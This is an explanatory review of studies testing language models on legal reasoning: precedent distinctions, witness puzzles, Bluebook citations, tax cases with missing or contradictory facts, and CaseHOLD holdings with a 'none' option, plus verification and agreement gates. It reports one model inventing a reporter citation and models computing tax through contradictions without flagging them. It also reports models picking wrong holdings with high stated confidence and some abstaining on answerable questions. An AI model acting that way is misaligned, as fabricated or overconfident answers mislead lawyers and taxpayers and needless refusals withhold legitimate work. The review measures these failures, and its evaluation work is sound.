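Something else must have made task 3 harder for the two models that did best on task 2. Perhaps they judge a distinction less accurately when they have to find and judge several in one response. The distinctions in task 2 may also have been easier than average, since the generator tailored its scenarios to each task. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b differed by 15 points on task 2 but finished within four questions of one another on task 3, which suggests that they may all have interpreted some part of the rules differently from the solver. The paper doesn't report whether they gave the same wrong answers, which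 would help to settle this.

The definitions leave some room for confusion. In the paper's worked example, the search for a factor that could downplay a distinction covers the current case, even though the distinction comes from that case, but the prompt tells models to search the other case. The analysis of gpt-oss-120b's mistake follows the prompt, so the error is probably in the example rather than the answer key.

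### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

The paper's title refers to the token counts. On task 2, GPT-5 used 45% more reasoning tokens on wrong answers than on right ones. The researchers say the pattern is consistent across models and suggest that models fall into unproductive loops on difficult problems.

Models used more tokens on wrong answers in eight of the ten comparisons, so "consistent" is too strong. In one of those eight, Gemini 2.5 Flash on task 3, the difference was only 27 tokens out of more than 15,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer tokens on its wrong answers in both tasks. The 45% figure for GPT-5 is based on about 20 wrong answers.

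Even where longer reasoning goes with more errors, this doesn't show that the length causes them. Harder questions probably take more steps and also produce more mistakes. To test whether length itself causes errors, someone would have to give a model the same questions with different limits on its reasoning.

The two versions of Qwen3 come closest to that comparison. Reasoning raised accuracy from 30% to 79% on task 2 and from zero to 34% on task 3. The reasoning version also used the most tokens of any model and had the best score on task 3. A buyer who chose a model for its short reasoning because of the paper's title would be making a mistake.

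The benefit varies a lot between legal tasks. On the German-law questions in *BenGER*, the same pair of Qwen3 models differed by only about four points. Wardas (2026) reports in *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* that reasoning models did worse at legal classification.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the three tasks with models released after GPT-5. The most relevant newer evidence is from a different rule-bound task, choosing which version of a statute applies to past events. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 2.1% without reasoning to 23.7% with high reasoning effort. It also reports that models tend to prefer newer law without properly checking whether it covers the events, and suggests that this habit keeps them from using the reasoning ability they have. These scores don't predict how GPT-5.4 would do on significant distinctions,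 but they are a reason not to assume that newer models have solved problems of this kind.

### Witnesses who accuse each other of lying

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) used a much simpler rule and longer puzzles in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*. They told models to believe every witness unless there is testimony that the witness is lying. If Alice says the train is late and Bob says Alice is lying, the model should not believe that the train is late. If Carol then says Bob is lying, Alice is credible again.

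In a single chain like this, the first witness is credible exactly when the number of witnesses is odd. Steging and colleagues generated 2,500 puzzles with chains of 1 to 25 witnesses, changing the names and statements so that models couldn't rely on memorized answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 77% correctly and GPT-4o 72%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Most of the models tended to answer yes. The published figures imply that GPT-4o was right on about 92% of the chains where the answer was yes and only 51% of those where it was no. GPT-4o-mini sometimes replaced the stated rule with a sensible-sounding one, rejecting Bob's accusation because nothing corroborated it, although the stated rule required no corroboration.

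In branching puzzles, several witnesses directly accuse Alice of lying. Suppose Bob and Charlie say she is lying, and Dan says Charlie is lying. Dan discredits Charlie, but nobody disputes Bob's claim, so the model should not believe Alice. GPT-4o followed the branch that ended with Dan, ignored Bob and believed her. It got the answer right when the researchers reversed the order of the statements. Across all 2,540 branching puzzles, shuffling the statements raised its accuracy from 52% to 75%.

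Accuracy on these branching puzzles needs careful interpretation because the correct answer is "no" in 91% of them. A program that always answered "no" would have scored higher than every model that took the full set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest, with 87% in the original order and 90% after shuffling.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did much better. It solved all 75 chains it received, including those with 25 witnesses. It also solved 91.6% of 262 branching puzzles that Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o got wrong. In all 22 of its errors, it treated a witness as credible when it shouldn't have. These models date from January 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may well solve every puzzle of this size, but the generator can add more witnesses.

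### Formatting a legal citation

The *Bluebook*, the standard manual for legal citations in the United States, has about 500 pages covering abbreviations, punctuation, typefaces and other details. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Matthew Dahl in which models reached only 77% accuracy even with the rules in the prompt.

That figure is out of date because the current version of the study, *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (Dahl and Martínez, 2025), uses a new benchmark and newer models. Each query gives complete and accurate information about a source and asks for its citation. The response must match the expert answer exactly, including the typeface. Without the rules, six models averaged 42.6%, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 51.3%.

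Dahl and Martínez then tried three ways of improving on this. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42.2% alone, 47.5% with reasoning and 63.1% with the relevant rules in the prompt. The questions have changed since 2025, so the lower score with the rules doesn't mean that models have become worse. Half of the new score is based on law review footnotes, on which the model scored 47.1% with the rules, compared with 79.2% on citations for court documents.

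Giving the model the rules helped most where it could apply them directly. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 79.1% on legislative documents but stayed at 10.5% on electronic versions of statutes, whose citations need an unusual set of abbreviations and dates.

In the third method, a model extracted the parts of the citation, such as the party names, volume and year, and an ordinary program applied the rules to arrange them. Average accuracy across the six models rose to 75.0%, and the best result was 85.5%. The program made no errors on the benchmark when it received correctly extracted parts, so the combined system's remaining errors came from the model's extraction. On 228 new citations, the program scored 98.2%.

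As with significant distinctions, strict scoring makes the results look worse than they would to a reader who just wants to find the source. With reasoning but without the rules, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25.3% on law review citations, and 64.5% when Dahl and Martínez ignored typeface. But some of the other errors would matter in court. One model had all the information it needed but failed to follow the formatting rules, and invented a reporter citation (the volume and page where a case is printed) for a case that was never published in a reporter.

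Students did better than language models on law review citation exams in a 2025 test by Dahl and Martínez. Five law reviews graded answers from OpenAI's o3, or in one case GPT-5, on the exams they use to select student editors. The model scored below every successful candidate at four of the five, and at one it ranked 119th out of 119.

### Constraints and impossible tasks

Because a tightly constrained task has an answer, a program can sometimes do the part that models get wrong. The solver answers every question about significant distinctions, and anyone can solve the witness puzzles by counting along each branch. More reasoning or clearer rules can also help models.

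The same remedies don't help when a task is infeasible. A program that formats citations perfectly can't supply a missing year, and reading two precedents more carefully won't turn up a factor that both share with the case if there isn't one.

All three benchmarks measure clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on well-formed questions that have a correct answer. None rewards abstention. When two cases have no significant distinctions, the correct answer to task 3 is an empty list, so returning one does not count as abstaining.

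Spotting the infeasible triples in the three-ply experiment only requires comparing lists of factors, which all six models did perfectly in task 1 when asked for distinctions. If that skill carries over, a model that argues from an irrelevant precedent may be able to detect the problem but fail to stop. This is a guess, because the two experiments used different models and the lists in task 1 had only four factors each. Running both tests on the same models would show how often a model compares the lists correctly but argues anyway.

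## Computing tax from missing or contradictory facts

In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave six models tax cases with a missing fact or two contradictory ones, and asked how much tax someone owed. In a separate request, they asked each model only whether the facts were complete and consistent. The four models that calculated tax most accurately usually calculated an amount despite a contradiction, but they found most of the same contradictions when asked to look for them.

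### Alice's tax for 2017

The cases come from the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA), which Guha and colleagues later included in LegalBench. Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme built SARA from nine simplified sections of the US tax code and 376 short invented cases (*A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, 2020). In 276 cases, the task is to decide whether a statement follows from the law and the facts. In the other 100, it is to calculate how much tax someone owes. They also translated the rules and cases by hand into Prolog, a logic programming language, and their program answers every question correctly. The answers don't match what anyone would owe today, because the simplified rules leave things out and some of the original sections have since changed.

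In one case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017 and her husband Bob earned nothing. They married that February and file separately. Using the dollar amounts in the text of the code, without adjusting for inflation, Alice takes a $3,000 standard deduction, a $2,000 exemption for herself and another $2,000 for a spouse with no income. That leaves $32,212 of taxable income:

Tax = $2,767.50 + 28% × ($32,212 − $18,450) = $6,621

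On a joint return, the standard deduction would double and all the taxable income would fall in the 15% band, so the tax would be about $4,400. Nobody can work out what Alice owes without knowing how the couple file.

Sadowski and Chudziak made two defective versions of this case. One omits the amount of Alice's income and says only that she "had income". The other keeps the statement that the couple file separately and adds that they file jointly. GPT-5 mini gave no figure when the amount was missing. On the contradictory version, it returned $6,621, the same answer it gave for the original case.

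The full test has 91 clean cases, 78 versions with a required number removed and 108 with a contradictory statement added. Of the contradictions, 49 concern marital status, 38 filing status and 21 dependents. The contradictory statements came from a fixed table, and a manual review removed versions without a real conflict. Each model was run on the full set three times.

For each case, the model received the rules, the facts and the question. It could return one number or null, and the instructions told it to return null if the facts didn't determine the tax. Using a fixed code for no answer avoids a problem with the three-ply test, where a model failed if it abstained in slightly different words.

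But the format also prevents a model from giving both figures and asking how the couple file, which is probably the best response to Alice. Sadowski and Chudziak stress that models returned the clean answer without signaling the conflict, but this is partly because the format allowed no signal except null. They chose this format to imitate software that passes the number straight to the next step, and the results apply best to that setting. A model answering in ordinary prose might have added a warning.

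### Calculating through a contradiction

| Model | Clean accuracy | Missing fact: abstained | Missing fact: clean answer | Contradiction: abstained | Contradiction: clean answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7 | 64.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4 | 27.4 | 0.9 | 14.8 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 | 92.3 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 76.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4 | 67.5 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 67.6 |
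| GPT-5.2 | 29.7 | 59.8 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9 | 85.0 | 0.0 | 43.2 | 7.4 |

*All figures are percentages and averages of three runs, from Sadowski and Chudziak. An answer counts as accurate, or as the clean answer, if it is within 10% of the correct tax for the clean case.*

The four most accurate models scored between 89% and 97% on clean cases. They abstained on 0% to 15% of contradictions, returned the clean answer on 63% to 76%, and gave a different figure on the remaining 19% to 32%. Some of those other answers may come from accepting the added statement, which for Alice would give about $4,400. That answer is no better supported than $6,621, so the share of contradictions for which a model gave any figure is a fairer measure of the failure. That share ranged from 85% for Qwen3.7-Plus to 100% for Kimi K2.5.

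All six models did better on missing facts, where they abstained on 27% to 92% of cases. Qwen3.7-Plus abstained least often, although it was the most precise on clean cases, with 90% of its answers within 1% of the correct tax. It answered $0 on up to 47% of the cases with a missing number. Because $0 is a valid answer for someone who owes no tax, software that uses the model's output would not reject it as invalid.

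Sadowski and Chudziak point out that models almost never returned the clean answer when a fact was missing, and they treat this as evidence that the failure is specific to contradictions. That is weak evidence, because no model can calculate $6,621 without knowing Alice's income. The abstention rates are a better comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained 92% of the time when a fact was missing but only 5% when facts contradicted each other, while the gap for Qwen3.7-Plus was much smaller, at 27% against 15%.

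The clean scores would have been surprising a few years ago. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) left out SARA's 100 tax calculations because GPT-3 handled such numbers poorly. Still, an answer within 10% can be the wrong number to put on a return, even if it incurs no penalty. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) applies the American rule that a return incurs a 20% penalty if it understates the tax by more than 10% or $5,000, whichever is greater.

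SARA has been public since 2020, so models may also have seen it in training. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested for this by asking models to pick the original wording of a case from a list of close paraphrases. GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning scored at least 67% after correction for chance and for its preference for certain list positions, on a scale where zero would mean no sign of familiarity. When they changed the numbers in both the rules and the cases, GPT-5.2's accuracy on tax calculations fell from 73% to 62%. GPT-5.2 is the only model in both studies, but the other five could also have seen SARA in training.

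The missing-fact results are evidence against the crudest kind of memorisation, in which a model has simply stored the answers. Such a model could have returned $6,621 even after Alice's income was removed, but the models returned the clean answer in at most 1.3% of these cases. Familiarity with SARA may still have helped them apply its rules.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 need separate treatment because both answered directly, without intermediate steps, and the response format held only a single number, which left them little room for arithmetic. GPT-5.2 scored 29.7% here, but with medium reasoning it got 72.9% of SARA's tax calculations exactly right in the test by Kordjamshidi and colleagues. The lower score therefore reflects the set-up more than the model's ability.

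Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 43% of cases with contradictory facts, but also on 16.5% of clean cases. When it did answer, its typical error was about the same size whether or not the facts conflicted. Sadowski and Chudziak attribute its abstentions to general uncertainty. They use these two models only to test whether a separate check changes the models' behavior.

### Asking the same model to check the facts

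The check is a verification call in which the model receives the same rules, facts and question but, instead of calculating anything, chooses one of three labels: "none" if the facts are sound, "missing" if a required fact is absent, or "contradiction" if two facts conflict. GPT-5 mini chose "contradiction" for the contradictory version of Alice's case and correctly named the two statements about how the couple file. The four most accurate models labelled 75% to 83% of the contradictions correctly, although they had abstained on at most 15% of them when asked to calculate the tax.

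Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing income figure stops the calculation because one step has no input. A contradiction supplies two inputs, so the model can use one of them and carry on. This explanation is plausible, but the test can't confirm it because the models returned only their final answers.

The wording of the two requests may also explain some of the gap. The solving request mentioned only the case where the facts don't determine the answer, while the verification request listed a contradiction as one of three possibilities. A model may look for conflicts mainly because the request mentions them. Telling the solver to return null if any two facts conflict would test this, but the paper reports no such run. If that instruction worked, a firm could get much of the benefit of verification without a second call.

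The contradiction gate combines the two calls. The solver returns a number or null, and the verifier returns a label. If the label is "contradiction", the gate replaces the solver's answer with null. Otherwise, it keeps the solver's answer. The calls can run at the same time because neither depends on the other's result.

| Model | Contradictions detected | Clean cases falsely flagged | Abstention without gate | Abstention with gate | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
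|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 77.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 77.2 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 75.3 | 0.7 | 14.8 | 77.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 83.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 70.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.2 | 4.4 | 43.2 | 78.4 | 0.0 |

*Percentages and averages of three runs, from Sadowski and Chudziak. The abstention rates are for the 108 contradictions.*

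The gate raised abstention on contradictions to between 71% and 83%. For GPT-5 mini, it stopped about 83 of the 108 contradictory cases but also blocked about 5 of the 91 clean ones. The model's accuracy on clean cases fell from 96.7% to 91.6%, the largest loss of any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had some clean cases blocked but lost no accuracy, because its answers to them were already wrong.

Whether the gate is worth using depends on how common contradictions are. Suppose a tax service handles 1,000 files and 50 of them contain a contradiction. At GPT-5 mini's rates, the gate would stop about 39 of those 50 and also 52 of the other 950, so more than half of its alarms would be false. Jurayj and colleagues price each refusal at $270, the average cost of filing taxes in the United States. At that price, the false alarms would cost about $14,000. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no false alarms in the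 test, but with only 91 cases, its true rate could still be 3% or 4%.

Repeating the calculation is much worse at detecting contradictory facts than the verification call. When Sadowski and Chudziak counted disagreement among a model's three solving runs as an abstention, they caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions and blocked 3% to 14% of clean cases. A model that resolves a contradiction the same way in every run produces no disagreement to detect. Repetition is better at catching mistakes when the facts are sound. Jurayj and colleagues found that accepting an answer only if two attempts agreed cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 24 to 9 in 100, with only three fewer correct ones.

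This comparison slightly disadvantages repetition because four of the six models ran at a setting that removes most of the randomness from their answers. Their three runs therefore had less chance to differ.

### Why the gate ignores the "missing" label

The verifier also flagged 95% to 100% of the cases with a number removed as missing facts, depending on the model. But it flagged about 80% of the clean cases too, so a system that blocked every flagged case would block most of the clean ones.

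The verifier flagged the clean cases for not giving the taxpayer's filing status, age or itemised deductions, or stating whether she was blind. These objections are fairly reasonable. Some of these facts affect the tax, since the code allows a larger deduction for people who are blind or at least 65, and a careful tax preparer would ask about them.

SARA's answer key follows Prolog's rule that a condition the program can't prove counts as false, so a case that never mentions blindness gets the answer for someone who can see. Whether a fact is missing depends on an agreed standard, as does whether precedents have "nothing in common". Stating SARA's convention in the verification request might make the label usable, but Sadowski and Chudziak don't report trying this.

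The solvers seem to have picked up the convention without help. GPT-5 mini answered all 91 clean cases but abstained on 64.5% of the cases with a missing number. In this test, solving worked better than verifying for finding missing facts, but worse for finding contradictions.

### Contradictions that the law can explain

The verifier's success varied with the subject of the contradiction. The four most accurate models detected 95% to 97% of conflicts over filing status and 78% to 83% of those over marital status, but only 30% to 59% of those over dependents. The rates for dependents are rough because there were only 21 such cases. GPT-5 mini's rate of 32%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 53%.

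A couple can't file both jointly and separately for the same year. But the statements that Alice has a son and that she has no dependents don't strictly contradict each other. A child counts as a dependent only if he meets tests of age, residence and support, and a 30-year-old son who supports himself wouldn't qualify. The conflict is defeasible, meaning that a further fact could remove it.

Some of these cases may therefore be answerable. If Alice has a son but the file also states that she has no dependents, it is reasonable to calculate her tax without dependents, so abstaining would be a false abstention. The clean answer could still be wrong, because it may count the son as a dependent. Leaving out the dependent cases raises the four models' detection rates to 86–89%.

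Marital status has a similar problem. Holzenberger and colleagues quote a provision of the code under which a person legally separated under a court decree "shall not be considered as married". A file could therefore correctly describe Alice as Bob's wife in one place and as unmarried for tax purposes in another. Sadowski and Chudziak removed the clearest cases, such as a widow whom the added sentence called unmarried, but the verifier may have been right to pass some of the rest.

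More fundamentally, the test never separates the type of defect from the type of fact. All the missing facts are numbers, and all the contradictions concern categories such as filing status. Sadowski and Chudziak avoided the opposite pairings because a reader can often infer a missing category from context, and might take a second income figure as a correction of the first. That is sensible for a clean test, but it leaves open whether models handle contradictions badly or simply give categories less attention. The test also omits cases with two different figures for the same income, which may be the most common conflict in a real tax file.

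Using one model as both solver and verifier is another weakness, since the same misunderstanding can affect both calls. A different model might catch what the solver misses, though it could also do worse. The test covers only simplified federal income tax, in cases a few sentences long. A conflict between two contracts, or between a witness statement and an email sent months earlier, could be much harder to find.

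### Facts that people don't know to mention

Sadowski and Chudziak chose which numbers to remove, whereas real people sometimes leave out a fact because they don't know it matters. Lou and Shin argue that this makes omission a particular risk for people without lawyers, who are far more common in state courts than in the federal cases mentioned earlier. About three-quarters of the roughly 20 million cases filed in state courts each year involve at least one self-represented party.

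Stienstra, Bataillon and Cantone (2011), in *Assistance to Pro Se Litigants in U.S. District Courts*, surveyed the chief judges of federal trial courts, and 61 replied. About half reported incomplete pleadings or other submissions in most or all cases with a self-represented party, and 58% said these litigants usually lacked knowledge of court decisions or other information that would help them. These are judges' impressions, and an incomplete submission might lack a form or a signature rather than a decisive fact.

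*Tighten, Cull and Focus* (2022) gives more direct evidence from a laboratory experiment in which laypeople and lawyers described the same dispute through a mock online court. The laypeople were worse at reporting the legally important details, and when they did include them, it was sometimes unclear why. However, some laypeople wrote very good claims and some lawyers wrote poor ones.

None of this evidence shows how a language model responds to such omissions. In a small test, Lou and Shin added typing errors and irrelevant sentences to exam questions but removed no facts. For evidence on omissions, they rely on research outside law, including AbstentionBench, a general test of unanswerable questions. Training models to reason made them abstain less on that test.

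The tax results probably overstate how often a model would notice what a layperson leaves out. In the version of Alice's case with no amount, the words "had income" still show that an amount is missing, but a layperson's omission may leave no such sign. Alice might not know that Bob's lack of income gives her an extra exemption, so she would have no reason to mention it, and her account would still look complete. Without that exemption, her tax comes to $7,181, which is $560 too much.

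The verifier's unwanted objections might be useful to someone in Alice's position if a program turned them into questions, asking about her age, her eyesight and her husband's income before giving a figure. But many of the answers wouldn't change the tax, and a long list of questions could put people off. Sadowski and Chudziak report how often the verifier chose the "missing" label, but not how often it named the fact they had removed, so it isn't clear that its questions would cover the right facts.

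## Choosing a court's holding when the right one is absent

The tax cases had defects in their facts, but legal research can also fail because the researcher hasn't found the authority that would support a point. In *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026), M. Mikail Demir took a standard test of identifying holdings, removed the right answer from nearly a third of the questions, and added an option saying none of the listed holdings applied. When the right answer was missing, the six models that generate text still picked a wrong holding on 38% to 86% of the questions.

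### How CaseHOLD makes its questions

American judges often follow a citation with a note in parentheses that begins with "holding that" and states what the cited case decided. In *When Does Pretraining Help?*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021) turned 53,137 of these notes into a collection of multiple-choice questions called CaseHOLD. Each question shows a passage from a court opinion with the note blanked out, and the model picks the missing holding from five options.

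The four wrong options are the holdings from other citations that are worded most like the right one. Zheng and colleagues measured similarity with a score that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. They excluded any holding that scored above 0.75, because two nearly identical options would make the question impossible.

In one question, a court says the defendants' use of the Del Monico's name for unrelated restaurants was likely to confuse consumers, and it cites a case called *CommScope*. In the right option, a plaintiff had a valid claim because the defendant deliberately registered a company name confusingly similar to the plaintiff's trademark. Three of the wrong options concern breach of contract or interference with business, and the fourth doesn't name the type of claim. A reader who follows the argument can find the answer without having heard of *CommScope*. A law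 student who tried the test got 94% right.

*Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) tested eight models on the 5,314 questions in CaseHOLD's test set. The best, GPT-4o, scored about 74%, and larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. When all eight models gave the same answer, it was right 92% of the time, but accuracy fell to 40% when they split between three answers.

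Demir used the same 5,314 questions in two versions, the original and an altered one with the sixth option, "none". In 1,670 of the altered questions, chosen at random, he replaced the right holding with the most similarly worded one from another question, keeping the 0.75 limit. The other 3,644 kept their right holding, so "none" was wrong. The replacements were about as similar to the removed holdings as CaseHOLD's own wrong options are, so they shouldn't stand out.

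### The *Bernal* question

In one altered question, a court declines to introduce "at this stage" a remedy that looks fairer to the appellant in hindsight. It cites *In re Bernal*, a federal appeals decision from 2000, and the model has to choose what *Bernal* held. All five holdings on the list mention a remedy:

- A: the remedy sought under the Fourth Amendment is suppression.
- B: a remedy in a case about prison conditions must address actual injuries.
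- C: there is no good reason to treat a claim raised too late differently from a remedy pursued too late.
- D: awarding benefits retroactively is a proper remedy.
- E: rendition is the remedy when there is no evidence.

Option C replaces the correct holding, so the right answer is "none". All six generative models chose C. Three of the four decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, chose "none".

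C is tempting because both the passage and the holding involve someone seeking a remedy too late. Nothing in the passage strictly rules C out, and a court could reasonably cite a case for that point there. "None" is right because the citing court wrote something else, which a reader can know only by recognising *Bernal* or by insisting on a closer fit.

This makes the altered questions less clear-cut than two lists of factors with nothing in common. The 0.75 limit excludes replacements that share most of their wording with the removed holding, but not ones that make the same point in different words, so some of the picks marked wrong may be defensible. *Commit or Abstain?* gives no human score for the altered version, so it's unclear how many questions a careful lawyer would get right. But a lawyer who cited *Bernal* for C because it suited her argument would very probably be misrepresenting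 the case.

### How often each model picked a holding anyway

| Model | Type | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | Wrong-pick rate | False abstention | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 78.3 | 63.9 | 30.1 | 26.2 | $0.035 |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 88.1 | 73.1 | 56.5 | 1.8 | $0.012 |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9 | 73.6 | 41.0 | 9.5 | $0.021 |
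| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2 | 58.2 | 60.8 | 9.5 | $0.058 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 88.2 | 78.4 | 37.8 | 4.2 | $0.659 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 75.2 | 56.5 | 81.1 | 2.6 | $0.066 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 77.6 | 62.1 | 67.1 | 2.8 | $0.077 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 70.9 | 57.0 | 65.1 | 7.7 | $0.234 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 74.6 | 60.8 | 61.6 | 7.0 | $0.065 |
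| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 67.4 | 50.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 | $0.084 |

*Percentages except for cost, from Demir. The wrong-pick rate covers the 1,670 questions with no correct holding, and false abstention covers the 3,644 that have one.*

Every model lost between 10 and 19 points of accuracy on the altered version. The generative models rarely chose "none" when the right holding was present, but most also failed to choose it when the right holding was missing. GPT-4o-mini picked a holding on 85.6% of those questions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so on 37.8%, the lowest rate among the generative models.

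Jev had the lowest wrong-pick rate, 30.1%, but it declined to answer 26.2% of the questions that included the right holding. Compared with Gemini, it made about 130 fewer wrong picks when the right holding was missing and wrongly declined about 800 more questions when it was present.

The wrong-pick rate also leaves out cases where the right holding is on the list but the model chooses a wrong one. The published rates imply that Jev made this error on about 13% of the questions with an answer and Gemini on about 10%. Across all 5,314 questions, Jev cited a wrong holding on roughly 18% and Gemini on roughly 19%, so Jev's caution gave it very little advantage over Gemini in this test.

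Demir concludes that the two kinds of model make opposite errors, with generative models answering too often and Jev abstaining too often. He thinks the difference comes from their training. The contrast depends heavily on Jev, though. The other three decision models had higher wrong-pick rates than Gemini, and pplx-decider declined fewer answerable questions than any generative model.

### What a decision model returns

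A decision model is built on a language model but writes no text. The user sends it a passage, a question and a list of options, and it returns a probability for each option. The probabilities add up to 1. The company TypeSafe released the first decision model, Jev, in September 2026, and a community index now lists more than 170 such models.

Suppose a decision model gives option C in the *Bernal* question a probability of 0.45, "none" 0.40, and the other four options a combined 0.15. Taking the most probable option would mean citing *Bernal* for C. But a law firm could abstain whenever "none" gets more than 0.30, and then the model's answer would be "none".

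The same threshold would also discard some right answers. If the model gave the correct holding 0.60 and "none" 0.35 on another question, the firm would still abstain. Lowering the threshold detects more questions where the correct holding is missing but causes more false abstentions, and raising it does the reverse.

The trade is better when the model more reliably separates questions that have a correct holding from those that don't. AUROC, a common measure of this, is the chance that the model gives "none" a higher probability on a random question without a correct holding than on a random question with one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The scores were 0.887 for pplx-decider, 0.856 for d1-ultra, 0.784 for Jev and 0.726 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions.

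So Jev is only third best at detecting when the holding is missing, and it had the lowest wrong-pick rate because it chooses "none" so readily. pplx-decider chooses "none" less readily. When its most probable option is taken as its answer, it detects 43.5% of the missing holdings. With a threshold that raises its false abstention rate from 1.8% to Gemini's 4.2%, it detects 57.7%. Gemini detects 62.2% but costs 55 times as much. Both pplx-decider and d1-ultra do better than the other five generative models at the same rate of false abstention.

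### How far to trust the probabilities

These probabilities are most useful if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it rates at 0.8 are right. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found that Jev's probabilities for options were well calibrated across 37 datasets. But *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) notes that calibration describes groups of predictions and doesn't guarantee that any one answer is correct.

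The probabilities also cover only the options on the list. If a firm sent five wrong holdings without a sixth option, the five probabilities would still add up to 1, leaving none for the possibility that all five are wrong. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, found a similar problem on true/false questions whose exact probabilities were known. When he counted a third possibility, "I don't know", the median accuracy of Jev's probabilities rose from 0.771 to 0.978.

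Setting a threshold on each holding to find every case that supports a point is riskier than setting one on "none". Munot (2026, *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*) gave three decision models the facts of European human-rights cases and asked which articles of the Convention had been violated. In cases with two to four violated articles, the highest and lowest probabilities for correct articles were 57 to 61 points apart on average. A low probability may only mean that the model gave most of the probability to another correct option.

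In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir had GPT-6 Luna state its confidence with each answer. The model picked a holding on 60% of the questions that had no correct one, and its stated confidence in those picks averaged 91%. Rejecting answers with a stated confidence below 90% removed many of these wrong picks, but a firm would need questions with known answers to find that cutoff.

### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

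A firm can also use a decision model to check a generative one. In what Demir calls the agreement gate, both models answer the question, and the system accepts the answer only if they choose the same option. Otherwise, it sends the question to a person. The contradiction gate for tax cases also used a second call, but to the same model.

Demir tested this on 3,720 of the altered questions, with Gemini 3.8 Flash answering and pplx-decider checking. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%. Unnecessary reviews, where the system flagged a question even though the right holding was on the list, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second model added about 1% to the price.

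About half of Gemini's wrong citations went undetected, each time because pplx-decider had chosen the same wrong holding. If the two models' errors were unrelated, they would match much less often. Both models seem prone to choosing the same wrong holdings, as the six generative models were with option C. A third model might catch some of these errors, but *Bernal* suggests that adding more generative models would help less than it would if their errors were unrelated.

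The 12.7% figure also understates the work left for people, because it excludes questions where the right holding was missing and the system correctly declined to cite one. A lawyer would still have to find an authority for those. On its own, Gemini correctly answered "none" on about 20% of all questions, so with the gate, at least about a third of questions would still need a person.

### When the gate is worth its cost

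To compare wrong citations with unnecessary reviews, Demir scores each method by a simple formula:

Cost = k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

Here, k is how many times worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. The table applies the formula to 100 questions. The last column, which is not in the paper, shows the result if a person checked every question without mistakes. The roughly 69 questions with the right holding on the list would then all count as unnecessary reviews.

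| Per 100 questions | Gemini alone | Agreement gate | Person checks all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 18.4 | 9.4 | 0 |
| Unnecessary reviews | 3.0 | 12.7 | about 69 |
| Cost at k = 1 | 21.4 | 22.1 | about 69 |
| Cost at k = 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 | about 69 |
| Cost at k = 10 | 187.0 | 106.7 | about 69 |

When k is 1, the gate costs slightly more than using Gemini alone. The two are equal when

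18.4k + 3.0 = 9.4k + 12.7

which gives k = 9.7 / 9.0, or about 1.08. The gate therefore pays as soon as a wrong citation is about 8% worse than an unnecessary review. Few lawyers would put it that low, since an unnecessary review costs someone the time to look up a case and a wrong citation can end in sanctions.

But the gate isn't cautious enough when k is high enough. Once a wrong citation is about six times as bad as an unnecessary review, having a person check everything results in a lower total loss than using the gate. At k = 10, the loss is 106.7 with the gate and about 69 with full checking.

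Demir's own results show the same pattern. He also tried a veto, which accepts the generative model's answer unless the decision model's probability of "none" is above a threshold. A cheaper method he tested calls the generative model only when the decision model is unsure. At k = 5, a method that combined the two models was best for every pair he tested. At k = 10, the best method for most pairs sent more than half of the questions to a person and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less.

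Nobody seems to have measured k for legal research, and Demir offers 1, 5 and 10 only as illustrations. The right value probably varies a lot, since a firm filing an appeal has more to lose from a wrong citation than a student preparing for class. As with the contradiction gate, the results also depend on how often the right holding is missing. Demir removed it from 31% of the questions, and no one knows the rate in ordinary research.

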